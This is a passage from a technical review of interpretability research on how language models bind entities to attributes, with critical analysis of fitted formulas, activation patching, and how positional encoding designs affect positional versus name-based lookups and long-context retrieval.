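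They solved this by dividing the inputs among the programs. A combined model might add $x$ and $y$ first when $x$ is at most 3, add $y$ and $z$ first when $x$ is 4 to 6, and add all three at once when $x$ is larger. Each input activates one program's variables, and the other programs' variables take a null value.

Such a combination could match the network without explaining it, because a program that specifies only that the network computes the total somewhere will match every intervention. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report both how often the combined model matches the network and the share of inputs that it assigns to a program with real intermediate steps. In one comparison on a second task, which used 64 expressions in Boolean logic, no single program covered more than half of the inputs when the match had to be perfect, while a combination of the programs covered 75 per cent.

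In the combined models of Pîslar and colleagues, the input selects one program, so a version for binding would use order for some prompts and the name for others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed this idea with a formula in which all three variables are active on every prompt and their contributions add up. The two versions differ in what happens in a single run, which is hard to determine from averages over many runs.

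### Fitting the weights

Each of the three indices can take 20 values, which gives $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches for each combination, or 1.2 million in all. The 8,000 include 1,160 combinations in which at least two lookups lead to the same group, which cannot occur with the main prompt pair. For every run, they converted the network's scores for the 20 candidate answers into probabilities. They then averaged the 150 sets of probabilities for each combination into one distribution.

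They used 70 per cent of these distributions to fit the weights, 15 per cent for validation and 15 per cent for the final test. An optimiser adjusted the weights step by step to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the formula's distribution differs from the network's.

For lists of twenty groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: one positional weight, three for the width, and twenty each for the lexical and reflexive tables. These are too few to memorise the training data, which consists of 5,600 distributions of twenty probabilities each. But the team fitted the weights separately for each model, task and target slot. Across gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it on the music and sports tasks, that makes twelve sets of weights, or 528 numbers.

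For questions about the middle entity in gemma-2-2b-it's music task, the published weights agree with the raw patching patterns. The width starts small, grows towards the middle of the list and shrinks again near the end. The lexical and reflexive weights are lower at the start, flat in the middle and higher at the end, and the reflexive weights are slightly larger than the lexical ones.

### What "95% agreement" means

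The paper's abstract gives the formula's accuracy as "95% agreement". This is a score on a similarity scale, not the percentage of answers the formula predicts.

The scale starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $K(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2(p_i/q_i)$, which measures how badly a distribution $q$ stands in for $p$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

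$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}K(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}K(q\,\|\,m)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome. Jensen–Shannon similarity is $1-\text{JSD}$, so a higher value means a closer match.

A formula can score a high similarity and still get the top group wrong. If the network gives three groups 40, 35 and 25 per cent and the formula predicts 35, 40 and 25, the similarity is 0.998. A formula can also get the top group right and score much lower. If it puts everything on one group, and the network gives that group 30 per cent and seven others 10 per cent each, the similarity is only 0.51.

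The comparison also covers only the twenty listed targets. Any probability that the network gives to other words drops out before the comparison begins.

### Scores with and without each term

These are the similarities for the music task. The columns give the target slot.

| Version of the formula | Gemma, 1 | Gemma, 2 | Gemma, 3 | Qwen, 1 | Qwen, 2 | Qwen, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
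| Measured positional curve (oracle) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Positional spike instead of a Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Positional Gaussian alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
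| Lexical term alone | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Reflexive term alone | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Certainty at the positional index | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

On the sports task the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in both models.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the row that puts all probability on the positional index the "prevailing view". In Gemma it averages 0.44, against 0.95 for the full formula and 0.50 for a uniform distribution. This comparison overstates the formula's advantage over lookup by order. A prediction that puts all its probability on one group scores 0.39 when the network assigns that group 20 per cent, however the network divides the rest, and someone can believe in lookup by order without believing that it is always certain.

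The positional Gaussian alone is a fairer version of the older view, since it uses only order but allows for blur. It averages 0.76 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen. So in Gemma, about three fifths of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from letting the positional prediction spread out. The rest comes from adding the name and the pointer. That gain is still large, and it is better evidence that order isn't the only signal.

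The shape of the positional term also matters. When the team kept all three terms but replaced the Gaussian with a spike, the score fell to about 0.85 in Gemma. Near misses in the middle of the list are common enough that a formula that leaves them out fits noticeably worse.

Removing the other terms confirms that their importance depends on the target slot. For questions about the first entity in Gemma, removing the reflexive term worsens the fit by 0.26, and removing the lexical term worsens it by 0.01. For questions about the last entity, removing the lexical term worsens the fit by 0.19, and removing the reflexive term worsens it by 0.02. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that an accurate model needs all three mechanisms. This is true across all the questions, but for the first or the last slot two terms do almost as well as three. At the first slot, the formula without the lexical term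 is even slightly closer to Gemma by one direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.30 against 0.31, where lower is better).

The pattern is similar in Qwen, but the reflexive term matters less at the first slot. Removing it there lowers the score by only 0.08, because the positional term alone already gives a score of 0.86.

The two rows with a single lexical or reflexive term need some caution because most of their scores are below the uniform baseline. The formula as written gives a uniform distribution when the remaining weights are zero, so a properly refitted version should never do much worse than that. Presumably these rows put all the probability on one group, as the positional baseline does, in which case their low scores reflect overconfidence as well as a weak signal.

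The oracle replaces the Gaussian with the positional curve that the team measured in the network and keeps the other two terms. This improves the fit by at most 0.02 in Gemma and by 0.04 to 0.06 in Qwen. The Qwen improvement is most of the formula's remaining error, so the quadratic width or the Gaussian shape suits Qwen less well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound, which holds only for formulas that add the three signals.

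### What averaging hides

The formula is fitted to averages over 150 prompts, and very different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose the network scores the positional group 5 points above the lexical group in half of the runs and 5 points below it in the other half. If these are the only two candidates, the higher-scoring group gets more than 99 per cent of the probability in each run, but each group averages 50 per cent. The formula would then assign both groups the same score, even though their scores differ by 5 points in every run.

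The model could be adding the signals from the three lookups or switching between them. Enouen and Galhotra allow for switching, noting that a model may use different mechanisms on different samples. A combined model of the kind Pîslar and colleagues defined could fit the averages if something about the prompt other than the three indices, such as how common a name is, selected the lookup. Scoring the formula on individual runs would help distinguish adding from switching, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues report only the averaged comparison.

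For the same reason, the fitted weights don't measure how many points each lookup adds inside the network. The team averaged probabilities, but the formula adds scores. If the network is confident in each run but inconsistent between runs, the fitted weights will be too small.

### What addition cannot express

In the network, the lexical spike shrinks when the reflexive index is close by. The formula cannot represent this, because $w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]$ doesn't depend on $i_R$.

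The formula also captures only part of the interaction between the name and the order. In the worked example, the probability of group 10 falls when the name leads to group 11 but its score stays at 1.3, whereas in the network the averaged score falls too.

These failures hardly affect the overall similarity, because the lexical and reflexive indices are neighbours in only 9.5 per cent of the combinations. If the formula scored 0.80 on those and 0.97 on the others, its average would still be 0.95. A table of scores by distance between the indices would show whether the formula does score lower on neighbouring indices.

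### How far the test reaches

The test combinations were not used to fit the formula, but they come from the same model, task, slot and list length as the training data. Each lexical index occurs in 400 combinations, about 280 of which were used for fitting. A high test score therefore shows that the effects of the three indices combine regularly enough to predict an unseen triple from others, since an irregular interaction would have lowered the score. It doesn't show that weights from the music task would work for sports, because the team refitted the weights for sports.

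The fitted weights also cannot be reused unchanged for a different list length. The width depends on $i_P/n$, so with fixed $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ the curve would be as wide halfway through a list of six as halfway through a list of twenty. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order becomes less reliable in the middle as lists grow, so these parameters must change with $n$. The lexical and reflexive tables also have no entries beyond the twentieth group.

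The abstract also reports that the formula "generalizes to substantially longer inputs" with filler text between the groups. The results for that experiment, answer shares and a confusion matrix, show that the general pattern survives moderate amounts of filler, but not that the fitted formula predicts the new distributions. Enouen and Galhotra likewise compared answer shares across 22 language models, and the shares differ too much between models to assume that one set of weights fits them all.

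### What a good fit can support

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, the psychologists Roberts and Pashler object to treating a close fit as support for a theory with free parameters. A reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule them out, and whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory.

The full formula's scores are precise, with confidence intervals narrower than 0.002. If the network had used order alone, and used it precisely, the fit would have produced a narrow Gaussian and spikes of zero. If it had used only names, the positional weight would have gone to zero. The formula would have scored well in either case, so the 0.95 alone is weak evidence that the network mixes lookups. The evidence for mixing is that the score drops when a term is removed.

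The formula allows only one positional hump, centred on the positional index, and makes that hump lower wherever it is wider. It would therefore have fitted badly if the network had often confused group 5 with group 15, or if its positional signal had been weak but sharp in the middle of the list. The twenty-entry tables barely constrain the fit, because they can follow any pattern of lexical strength along the list. The fitted weights rise near the end of the list, but the formula does not explain why.

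A good match doesn't rule out other explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute "exclusive or", a logical function of two inputs, and tested two different algorithms as explanations of the network. Both matched it perfectly under intervention, each at several places in the network. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared their formula with simpler versions of itself, two baselines and the oracle, but not with a different formula of similar flexibility. An obvious alternative would mix probabilities instead of scores, using order in some fraction of runs, the name in another and the pointer in the rest, and would also produce one hump and two spikes.

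Another well-known criticism of causal abstraction applies less strongly here. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) studied methods that learn an *alignment map*, a function that translates a network's vectors into a program's variables. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any program. In one experiment, language models with random weights got a perfect alignment score on a task they could not perform.

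Whole-vector patching learns no such map. It copies everything the final token holds, so no flexible translation could perform the program's computation. Only the formula is fitted, and its 44 numbers allow far less flexibility than an unrestricted map. However, a whole-vector patch cannot show that the network stores $P$, $L$ and $R$ separately. Showing that would require finding a part of the vector for each, and then the choice of map would matter again. Geiger and colleagues mention that some neuroscientists find even the common restriction to linear maps too permissive, while others find it too restrictive.

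Patched networks may behave unnaturally. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Unnatural internal states would undermine the claim that the same sum operates on ordinary text, but not the narrower claim that a patched network's answers follow from three indices, because the formula describes exactly those patched runs. Liu and Chen found no sign of unnatural activity behind successful whole-vector patches, but they didn't test binding. When they planted hidden pathways whose units stayed within range, their check caught at most 2.6 per cent of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

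Ordinary prompts would be a more demanding test of the formula, because in them all three lookups lead to the same group, which happens in only 20 of the 8,000 fitted combinations. With the illustrative weights from the worked example, order and the name together give group 10 a score of 3.3 and a probability of 46 per cent, far higher than any other group's. If an unpatched network gave the right answer nearly all of its probability where the fitted formula predicted much less, weights learned from conflicts would understate the combined effect of the signals when they agree.

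## Differences between models, tasks and positional encodings

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched nine models, from gemma-2-2b-it to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and found the same pattern in all of them. Order determines the answer near the ends of the list, the name and the pointer have most of their effect in the middle, and the mixed outcomes cluster around the positional index. They call this "a universal strategy".

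The balance between the lookups still varies, with the positional lookup getting stronger in larger Qwen models. The formula's fits also differ more between models than between tasks. On the sports task, a prediction that puts all its probability on the positional index scored 0.40 to 0.46 in gemma-2-2b-it and 0.51 to 0.57 in qwen2.5-7b-it, close to each model's scores on music.

But all nine models encode token positions the same way in every layer, and the pattern might depend on that design. Many newer models combine several kinds of attention, often with different positional encodings. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) names Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 as examples. In September 2026, Enouen and Galhotra extended the patching experiment to such models.

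### How attention represents position

The usual method is *rotary positional encoding*, or RoPE. As *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it, RoPE divides each attention query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. We can picture a pair as an arrow in a plane. If the query is at place $m$, the key is at place $n$, and the angle between their arrows was $\phi$ before the rotation, the pair contributes

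$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\phi + (n-m)\theta\big)$$

to the match score, where $\theta$ is the pair's rotation per token. Only the distance $n-m$ matters, so two words match equally well anywhere in the text if they are equally far apart.

Each pair rotates at its own speed, $\theta_\ell = b^{-2\ell/d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\ell$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$, and $b$ is a constant called the *base*. With 64 coordinates and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. A base of one million lengthens the slowest turn to about 4 million tokens without changing the fastest.

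Rotary positional encodings (RoPE) rotate pairs of query and key dimensions at different speeds. The fastest pairs can distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slowest barely move over a short text, so their contribution depends almost entirely on content. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports that Gemma 7B builds position-based attention patterns from the fastest rotations but mostly uses the slowest, which probably carry meaning. The paper also proposes a variant, p-RoPE, that leaves the slowest pairs unrotated.

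RoPE encodes distance in tokens, so the network has to compute the ordering ID that the positional lookup uses, such as a code for "third group".

A layer with no positional encoding, or NoPE, omits the rotation, so its match scores depend only on what earlier layers have written into the two vectors. Some information about order remains, because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) shows that each token's approximate position can still be recovered from the activations of models with no positional encoding in any layer, and conjectures that this restriction on attention is the reason. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/10 at the tenth token and 1/100 at the hundredth. These weights distinguish early tokens from late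 ones, but the weights at the hundredth and hundred-and-first tokens differ by only about 0.0001.

In *sliding-window attention* with a window of $w$ tokens, the token at place $t$ can attend only to places $t-w+1$ to $t$. Layers with such a window are *local*, and those without one are *global*. Local layers reduce the computation needed to process long texts, while global layers do most of the long-distance retrieval. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, restricted the global layers of several trained models to about 2,048 tokens, and the models became much worse at predicting words that depend on distant text. Restricting the other layers in the same way made little difference.

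### The comparison of 22 models

Enouen and Galhotra call a model a *hybrid* if its positional encoding varies between layers. Four of their eight families qualify:

- Command R7B has RoPE in its local layers and NoPE in its global layers.
- SmolLM3 has no sliding windows and drops RoPE from one layer in four.
- Gemma-3 has RoPE everywhere, with a base of 10,000 in local layers and one million in global layers.
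- Gemma-4 is similar to Gemma-3 but has p-RoPE in its global layers.

The other families apply the same RoPE in every layer. Gemma-2 is one of them, even though half of its layers are local.

The *positional ratio* summarises each model in one number:

$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L+R}$$

Here $P$, $L$ and $R$ are the positional, lexical and reflexive shares. The denominator combines the two "semantic" lookups, so equal shares give a ratio of 0.5. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) makes a related distinction between individual heads, by whether their attention stays at the same places or follows the tokens when the tokens are rearranged.

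Each model's shares come from 29,000 patched trials with lists of twenty groups, pooled over all 29 combinations of task and question. The shares are percentages of all trials:

| Model | Encoding | Ratio | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | No effect | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | RoPE | 1.85 | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 7.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RoPE | 1.28 | 36.0 | 16.7 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
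| Qwen2.5 32B | RoPE | 1.27 | 37.9 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | RoPE | 1.05 | 28.8 | 16.7 | 10.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | RoPE | 0.98 | 33.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 8.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | RoPE | 0.92 | 29.3 | 18.9 | 12.9 | 3.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | RoPE | 0.86 | 30.5 | 20.5 | 15.0 | 3.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | RoPE | 0.82 | 27.6 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 2.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | RoPE | 0.82 | 26.3 | 18.1 | 14.1 | 3.5 | 38.0 |
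| Qwen3 1.7B | RoPE | 0.72 | 22.5 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 43.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | RoPE | 0.67 | 29.1 | 21.9 | 21.7 | 1.9 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | RoPE | 0.65 | 26.2 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 2.2 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | RoPE | 0.59 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| Command R7B | Hybrid | 0.53 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hybrid | 0.49 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 2.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Hybrid | 0.48 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 23.7 | 1.9 | 28.5 |
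| Gemma-3 12B | Hybrid | 0.38 | 21.9 | 23.3 | 34.8 | 2.6 | 17.4 |
| Gemma-4 31B | Hybrid | 0.38 | 21.2 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-4 4B | Hybrid | 0.38 | 17.6 | 28.4 | 18.5 | 22.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Hybrid | 0.34 | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-4 12B | Hybrid | 0.31 | 12.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4 2B | Hybrid | 0.28 | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 3.0 | 18.8 |

The ratio is at least 0.59 in every RoPE model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid. The positional share is the largest of the three in all the RoPE models but in none of the hybrids. If the eight families were ranked at random, the four hybrid families would take the last four places only once in 70 rankings. The split is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the families also differ in training data, size and many other ways. Age alone doesn't explain it, since Qwen3 and Gemma-3 both date from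 2025 and are on opposite sides.

Enouen and Galhotra write that RoPE models "rely primarily" on the positional lookup. This is true only in that its share is larger than either of the others. Only four of the thirteen RoPE models have a ratio above 1, so in the other nine the lexical and reflexive lookups together determine more answers than the positional lookup does.

The table also supports the trend with size that Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw in Qwen. The positional share in Qwen2.5 rises from 27.6 per cent in the 3B model to 46.0 per cent in the 72B model, although the ratio is flat between 7B and 32B. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 also become more positional as they grow, but in Gemma-3 the ratio falls from 0.48 to 0.34 and the reflexive share nearly doubles. Larger models therefore don't always use order more. In these families, size seems to strengthen whichever kind of lookup the design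 already favours, but Gemma-4 shows no steady trend.

### Effects of the task and the target slot

RoPE models have higher ratios than hybrids in the pooled trials, but on some tasks a hybrid has a higher ratio than a RoPE model. The most positional models still differ clearly from the most semantic ones across the tasks.

Pooling also gives the boxes task slightly less weight than the others, because it has one fewer target slot. Enouen and Galhotra describe boxes as a task with a strong lexical bias, so a ratio measured on boxes alone would be lower than the pooled ratio.

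The target slot mainly determines which of the two semantic lookups a model uses, and this has no effect on the ratio as long as their sum stays the same. But the sum need not stay the same. In the fits by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the slot changes how much order explains by itself, and it does so differently in the two models they fitted. These are the scores of the positional curve alone on the sports task:

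| Model | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| qwen2.5-7b-it | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Order explains Gemma's answers least well, and Qwen's best, when the target comes first. The music task shows the same contrast. A likely reason is that the pointer, which is the main alternative to order for questions about the first entity, is weaker in this Qwen model. The reflexive share in the pooled trials is 11.4 per cent for this model and 23.6 per cent for the small Gemma model. Comparing models on only one slot could therefore exaggerate or hide a difference between them, which is a good reason to pool all the slots.

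### How firm the division is

Llama-3.1 8B's ratio of 0.59 is close to Command R7B's 0.53. Moving 1.7 per cent of Llama's trials from the positional to the semantic side would make the ratios equal. Sampling error in 29,000 trials is much smaller than this, so the two models do differ on these prompts. But the ratio excludes the 27.4 per cent of Llama's answers that match none of the lookups.

Many mixed outcomes are near misses by the positional lookup. If the same fraction of mixed outcomes came from near misses in every model, SmolLM3 would have a higher ratio than Llama-3.1 8B once that fraction passed 27 per cent, because SmolLM3 has so many mixed outcomes. If all mixed outcomes counted as positional, the ratio would be 1.56 for SmolLM3 and 1.27 for Command R7B. Three RoPE models would have similar or lower ratios: Gemma-2 9B at 1.25, Llama-3.1 8B at 1.27 and Gemma-2 2B at 1.41.

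Even after the recount, the seven Gemma hybrids would remain below every RoPE model, at 1.08 or less. The contrast with the RoPE models therefore holds for the newer Gemma models but not for SmolLM3 and Command R7B, the only two models in the comparison with NoPE layers. A confusion matrix for each of these two would show how many of their mixed answers come from groups next to the positional index.

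In Gemma-4 12B, the patch had no effect in 40.3 per cent of trials, even though the experimenters patched four tokens, so the model's ratio describes only about half of its trials. The rate is also high in Gemma-4 4B and Llama-3.1 70B. If patching tends to fail when the model uses one particular lookup, the remaining trials misrepresent the balance between lookups.

### Models trained for comparison

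Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the encoding. Enouen and Galhotra therefore used the same 665-million-parameter models as in their missing-word test, which Qiao and colleagues had trained with identical settings apart from the design of their attention. One design has only global layers, all with RoPE. Another alternates global layers with local ones that have a window of 128 tokens, and uses RoPE in both. The third alternates them in the same way but has no RoPE in its global layers. Qiao and colleagues trained all three on 100 billion tokens with texts of up to 16,000 tokens ("16K"), then on 5 billion more with texts of up to 32,000 ("32K").

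The patching experiment used 10,000 trials per model on the boxes task, with a target that comes last in its group. Enouen and Galhotra also trained linear probes at the same layer on the vector at each listed box label, to predict the label's place among the twenty and the object in that box.

| Training | Design | Positional | Lexical | Ratio | Probe for place | Probe for object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
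| 16K | RoPE | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| 16K | RoPE with windows | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| 16K | Windows, NoPE in global layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |
| 32K | RoPE | 15.9% | 60.6% | 0.26 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| 32K | RoPE with windows | 16.2% | 57.5% | 0.27 | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| 32K | Windows, NoPE in global layers | 9.5% | 71.9% | 0.13 | 83.9% | 99.5% |

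Adding windows alone did not make the models less positional, and at 16K it raised the ratio. Also removing RoPE from the global layers cut the ratio to about half that of the RoPE model. Mixed outcomes also fell, from 24.1 to 20.0 per cent at 16K, so counting them as near misses would show the same shift. This comparison is better evidence about the encoding than the one between released models, because the data and training recipe are the same.

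The evidence still comes from a single model family with one training run per design, since the 32K models are continuations of the 16K ones. With the encoding unchanged, the extra training lowered the ratio from 0.40 to 0.27 in the model with windows and RoPE, a drop as large as the difference between the RoPE and NoPE designs at 32K. Several runs of each design from different random starts would show how much of that difference is due to the encoding.

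The absolute numbers don't transfer to other tasks either. On the boxes task, even the pure RoPE model answers mostly by name, and its ratio of 0.30 is lower than that of every hybrid in the larger comparison except Gemma-4 2B.

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the NoPE design makes ordering IDs harder to form. The layers with RoPE can attend only to nearby tokens, while the layers that can attend to the whole text have to infer positions without an encoding. If the resulting codes are poor, training will strengthen the semantic lookups instead. The probe results fit this explanation, because the code for position gets worse while the information about the object remains nearly perfect.

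But probe accuracy and the ratio don't always rise and fall together. Adding windows at 16K lowered the place probe's accuracy by 3.2 points but raised the ratio. In the RoPE model, the probe identified the right place 94.8 per cent of the time, but only 17.6 per cent of the patched answers followed the positional prediction. Something other than the code at the listed labels must limit the positional lookup there, perhaps the matching code at the final token, which the probe did not cover. In the NoPE design, the probe's accuracy was 82.7 per cent, still far above the 5 per cent expected by chance.

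The account also predicts a stronger shift when the window is smaller relative to the text, but nobody has tested this. The account fits Command R7B well and the other hybrids less well. SmolLM3 has no windows, so its RoPE layers can attend to the whole text. Gemma-3 has windows and uses RoPE in every layer, like the controlled design that showed no shift, yet its ratios are among the lowest. Its global layers differ in having a much higher RoPE base, and it has five local layers for each global one. Either feature could matter, as could its training.

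The windows themselves cannot be an obstacle on these prompts, because a list of twenty groups is perhaps two hundred tokens long and the windows in the released hybrids range from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Any effect of the windows must come from what the models learned during training on longer texts. Even so, the retrieval layer was a global layer in every hybrid that has both global and windowed layers, which agrees with Qiao and colleagues' finding that global layers do most of the retrieval.

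### Returning several values and choosing among similar keys

Whether the balance of lookups matters in practice is a separate question. Qiao and colleagues found that the NoPE design improved scores on RULER, a benchmark of thirteen artificial tasks on long texts. In eight of them, the model has to find a "needle", such as a sentence that pairs a key with a number, in a long "haystack" of other text.

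Enouen and Galhotra re-evaluated the same models with 500 samples per task. At 16K, the NoPE design scored 58.3 overall and the RoPE design 47.1. The advantage was smaller in the original evaluation, 52.88 against 47.17, so NoPE's advantage is more certain than its size.

The NoPE design's gain over the RoPE design comes from particular tasks. The NoPE design scored 80.8 against 35.0 on the task where the model has to return all the values of one key, and 85.7 against 35.0 on the task where it has to return the values of several keys. But on the simplest task with competing keys, where the model has to choose one key and ignore the others, the NoPE design scored 78.0 and the RoPE design 91.2. The NoPE design also brought no consistent gain on tracking variables or counting common words.

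To examine the loss, Enouen and Galhotra built a task with four needles hidden in a collection of essays. Each key consists of four hyphenated words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and each value is a seven-digit number. The model has to return the value for one key, and the experimenters vary how many words all four keys share. These are the percentages of correct answers at 16K:

| Design | No shared words | One | Two | Three |
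|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 97.0 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 70.8 |
| RoPE with windows | 92.6 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 60.2 |
| Windows, NoPE in global layers | 88.2 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 52.6 |

The NoPE design is worst at every level. It trails RoPE by 8.8 points with no shared words, 27.2 points with two, and 18.2 points with three, where all the models perform poorly. This ranking is the reverse of the one for returning several values.

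Enouen and Galhotra conclude that the shift towards semantic lookups "predicts" both results. A lookup by content can match every relevant needle, which helps when the task needs all of them and hurts when only one is right.

One objection is that the design with windows and RoPE also loses accuracy, although its balance of lookups hardly differs from that of the pure RoPE design. At 32K, with two shared words, it scored 57.4 per cent against 82.6 for pure RoPE. Enouen and Galhotra reply by analysing the errors at 32K. Between 82 and 94 per cent of the NoPE design's errors were values belonging to a competing key. In the design with windows and RoPE, about half of the errors contained none of the four values and were mostly broken, repetitive text.

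Multiplying these percentages by the error rates strengthens the reply. With two shared words, the RoPE model returned a competitor's value in about 15 per cent of all trials, the model with windows and RoPE in about 22 per cent, and the NoPE model in about 44 per cent. Across the four levels, windows alone raised the rate of such errors by 3 to 7 points over the RoPE model's, while the NoPE design raised it by 20 to 29. Windows therefore account for only a small part of the NoPE design's confusion at 32K. There is no similar breakdown for 16K, where windows alone also lowered accuracy by about 9 points with two shared words.

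The link between the lookups and the confusion is still indirect. A positional lookup also starts from the key in the question, because it must find that key's group before it can use the group's place. Similar keys could disrupt this step too, so it isn't obvious why a model that used order should be so much better protected. Enouen and Galhotra measured the balance of lookups on short lists of boxes, but measured the confusion on essays thousands of tokens long. The two measurements can be compared across only three separately trained models.

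One RULER result also complicates the account. The NoPE design made some of its largest gains on a task whose entire haystack consists of competing key-value pairs, where it should have done badly if it were generally bad at rejecting competitors. It may have gained there by copying the answer better, because the values are long random strings and it also gained a lot on a single-needle task with such values. The keys are random strings too, which may be easier to tell apart than phrases with shared words.

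Research on NoPE layers offers a more direct explanation of the confusion. Liu and colleagues trained models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters and recorded where individual heads attended in a needle task. NoPE heads had the needle among their 64 most-attended tokens more often than RoPE heads did, but they also spread their attention more widely. Liu and colleagues describe this as coarse localisation that needs other heads to remove noise. In models where half of the heads had NoPE, disturbing the other heads did more damage than disturbing the NoPE heads, and a ratio of three RoPE heads to one NoPE head usually worked best. Attention this broad would tend to pick up similar keys along with the right one, whichever of the three lookups produced the final answer.

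### Hybrids with linear attention

Another common design replaces most attention layers with *linear attention*, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of a separate key and value for every token. In one version, Mamba-2, Qiao and colleagues write the summary and the output at token $t$ as

$$S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad O_t = S_t q_t$$

where $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's query, key and value, and $\gamma_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older content fade. The matrix $S_t$ stays the same size however long the text is. A few ordinary attention layers remain, because the summary loses details.

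Enouen and Galhotra ran the full set of 29 combinations on three such models:

| Model | Ordinary attention layers | Linear layers per ordinary layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | Global, p-RoPE | 3 | 0.72 |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B | Global, NoPE | 9 | 0.60 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | Local, p-RoPE | 2 | 0.59 |

None of them has a ratio as low as the hybrids in the main comparison. Granite's few ordinary attention layers have no positional encoding, so NoPE in the global layers doesn't always go with a low positional ratio. A plausible reason is that Granite's other layers can carry information about order across the whole text, whereas a sliding-window layer cannot. The factor $\gamma_t$ makes a token's contribution depend on how much text has followed it. Liu and colleagues found that linear attention with this kind of fading behaves much like RoPE attention in their tests of where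 heads attend and how widely.

The ratios for Granite and RecurrentGemma need more caution, because nearly half of the answers in these two models fit none of the three lookups. Among the answers that fit one, fewer than 10 per cent are reflexive, a lower proportion than in any other model tested. Enouen and Galhotra leave open whether these models have another lookup or are too small to do the tasks cleanly.

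The patching method may also be poorly suited to linear layers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Granite models dictionaries of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, they identified a block of three linear layers, just before an ordinary attention layer, that prepares the attention query for the lookup. When they replaced the block's output at the final token with its output from a run with a different question, the model gave the answer to that other question in 99 per cent of cases.

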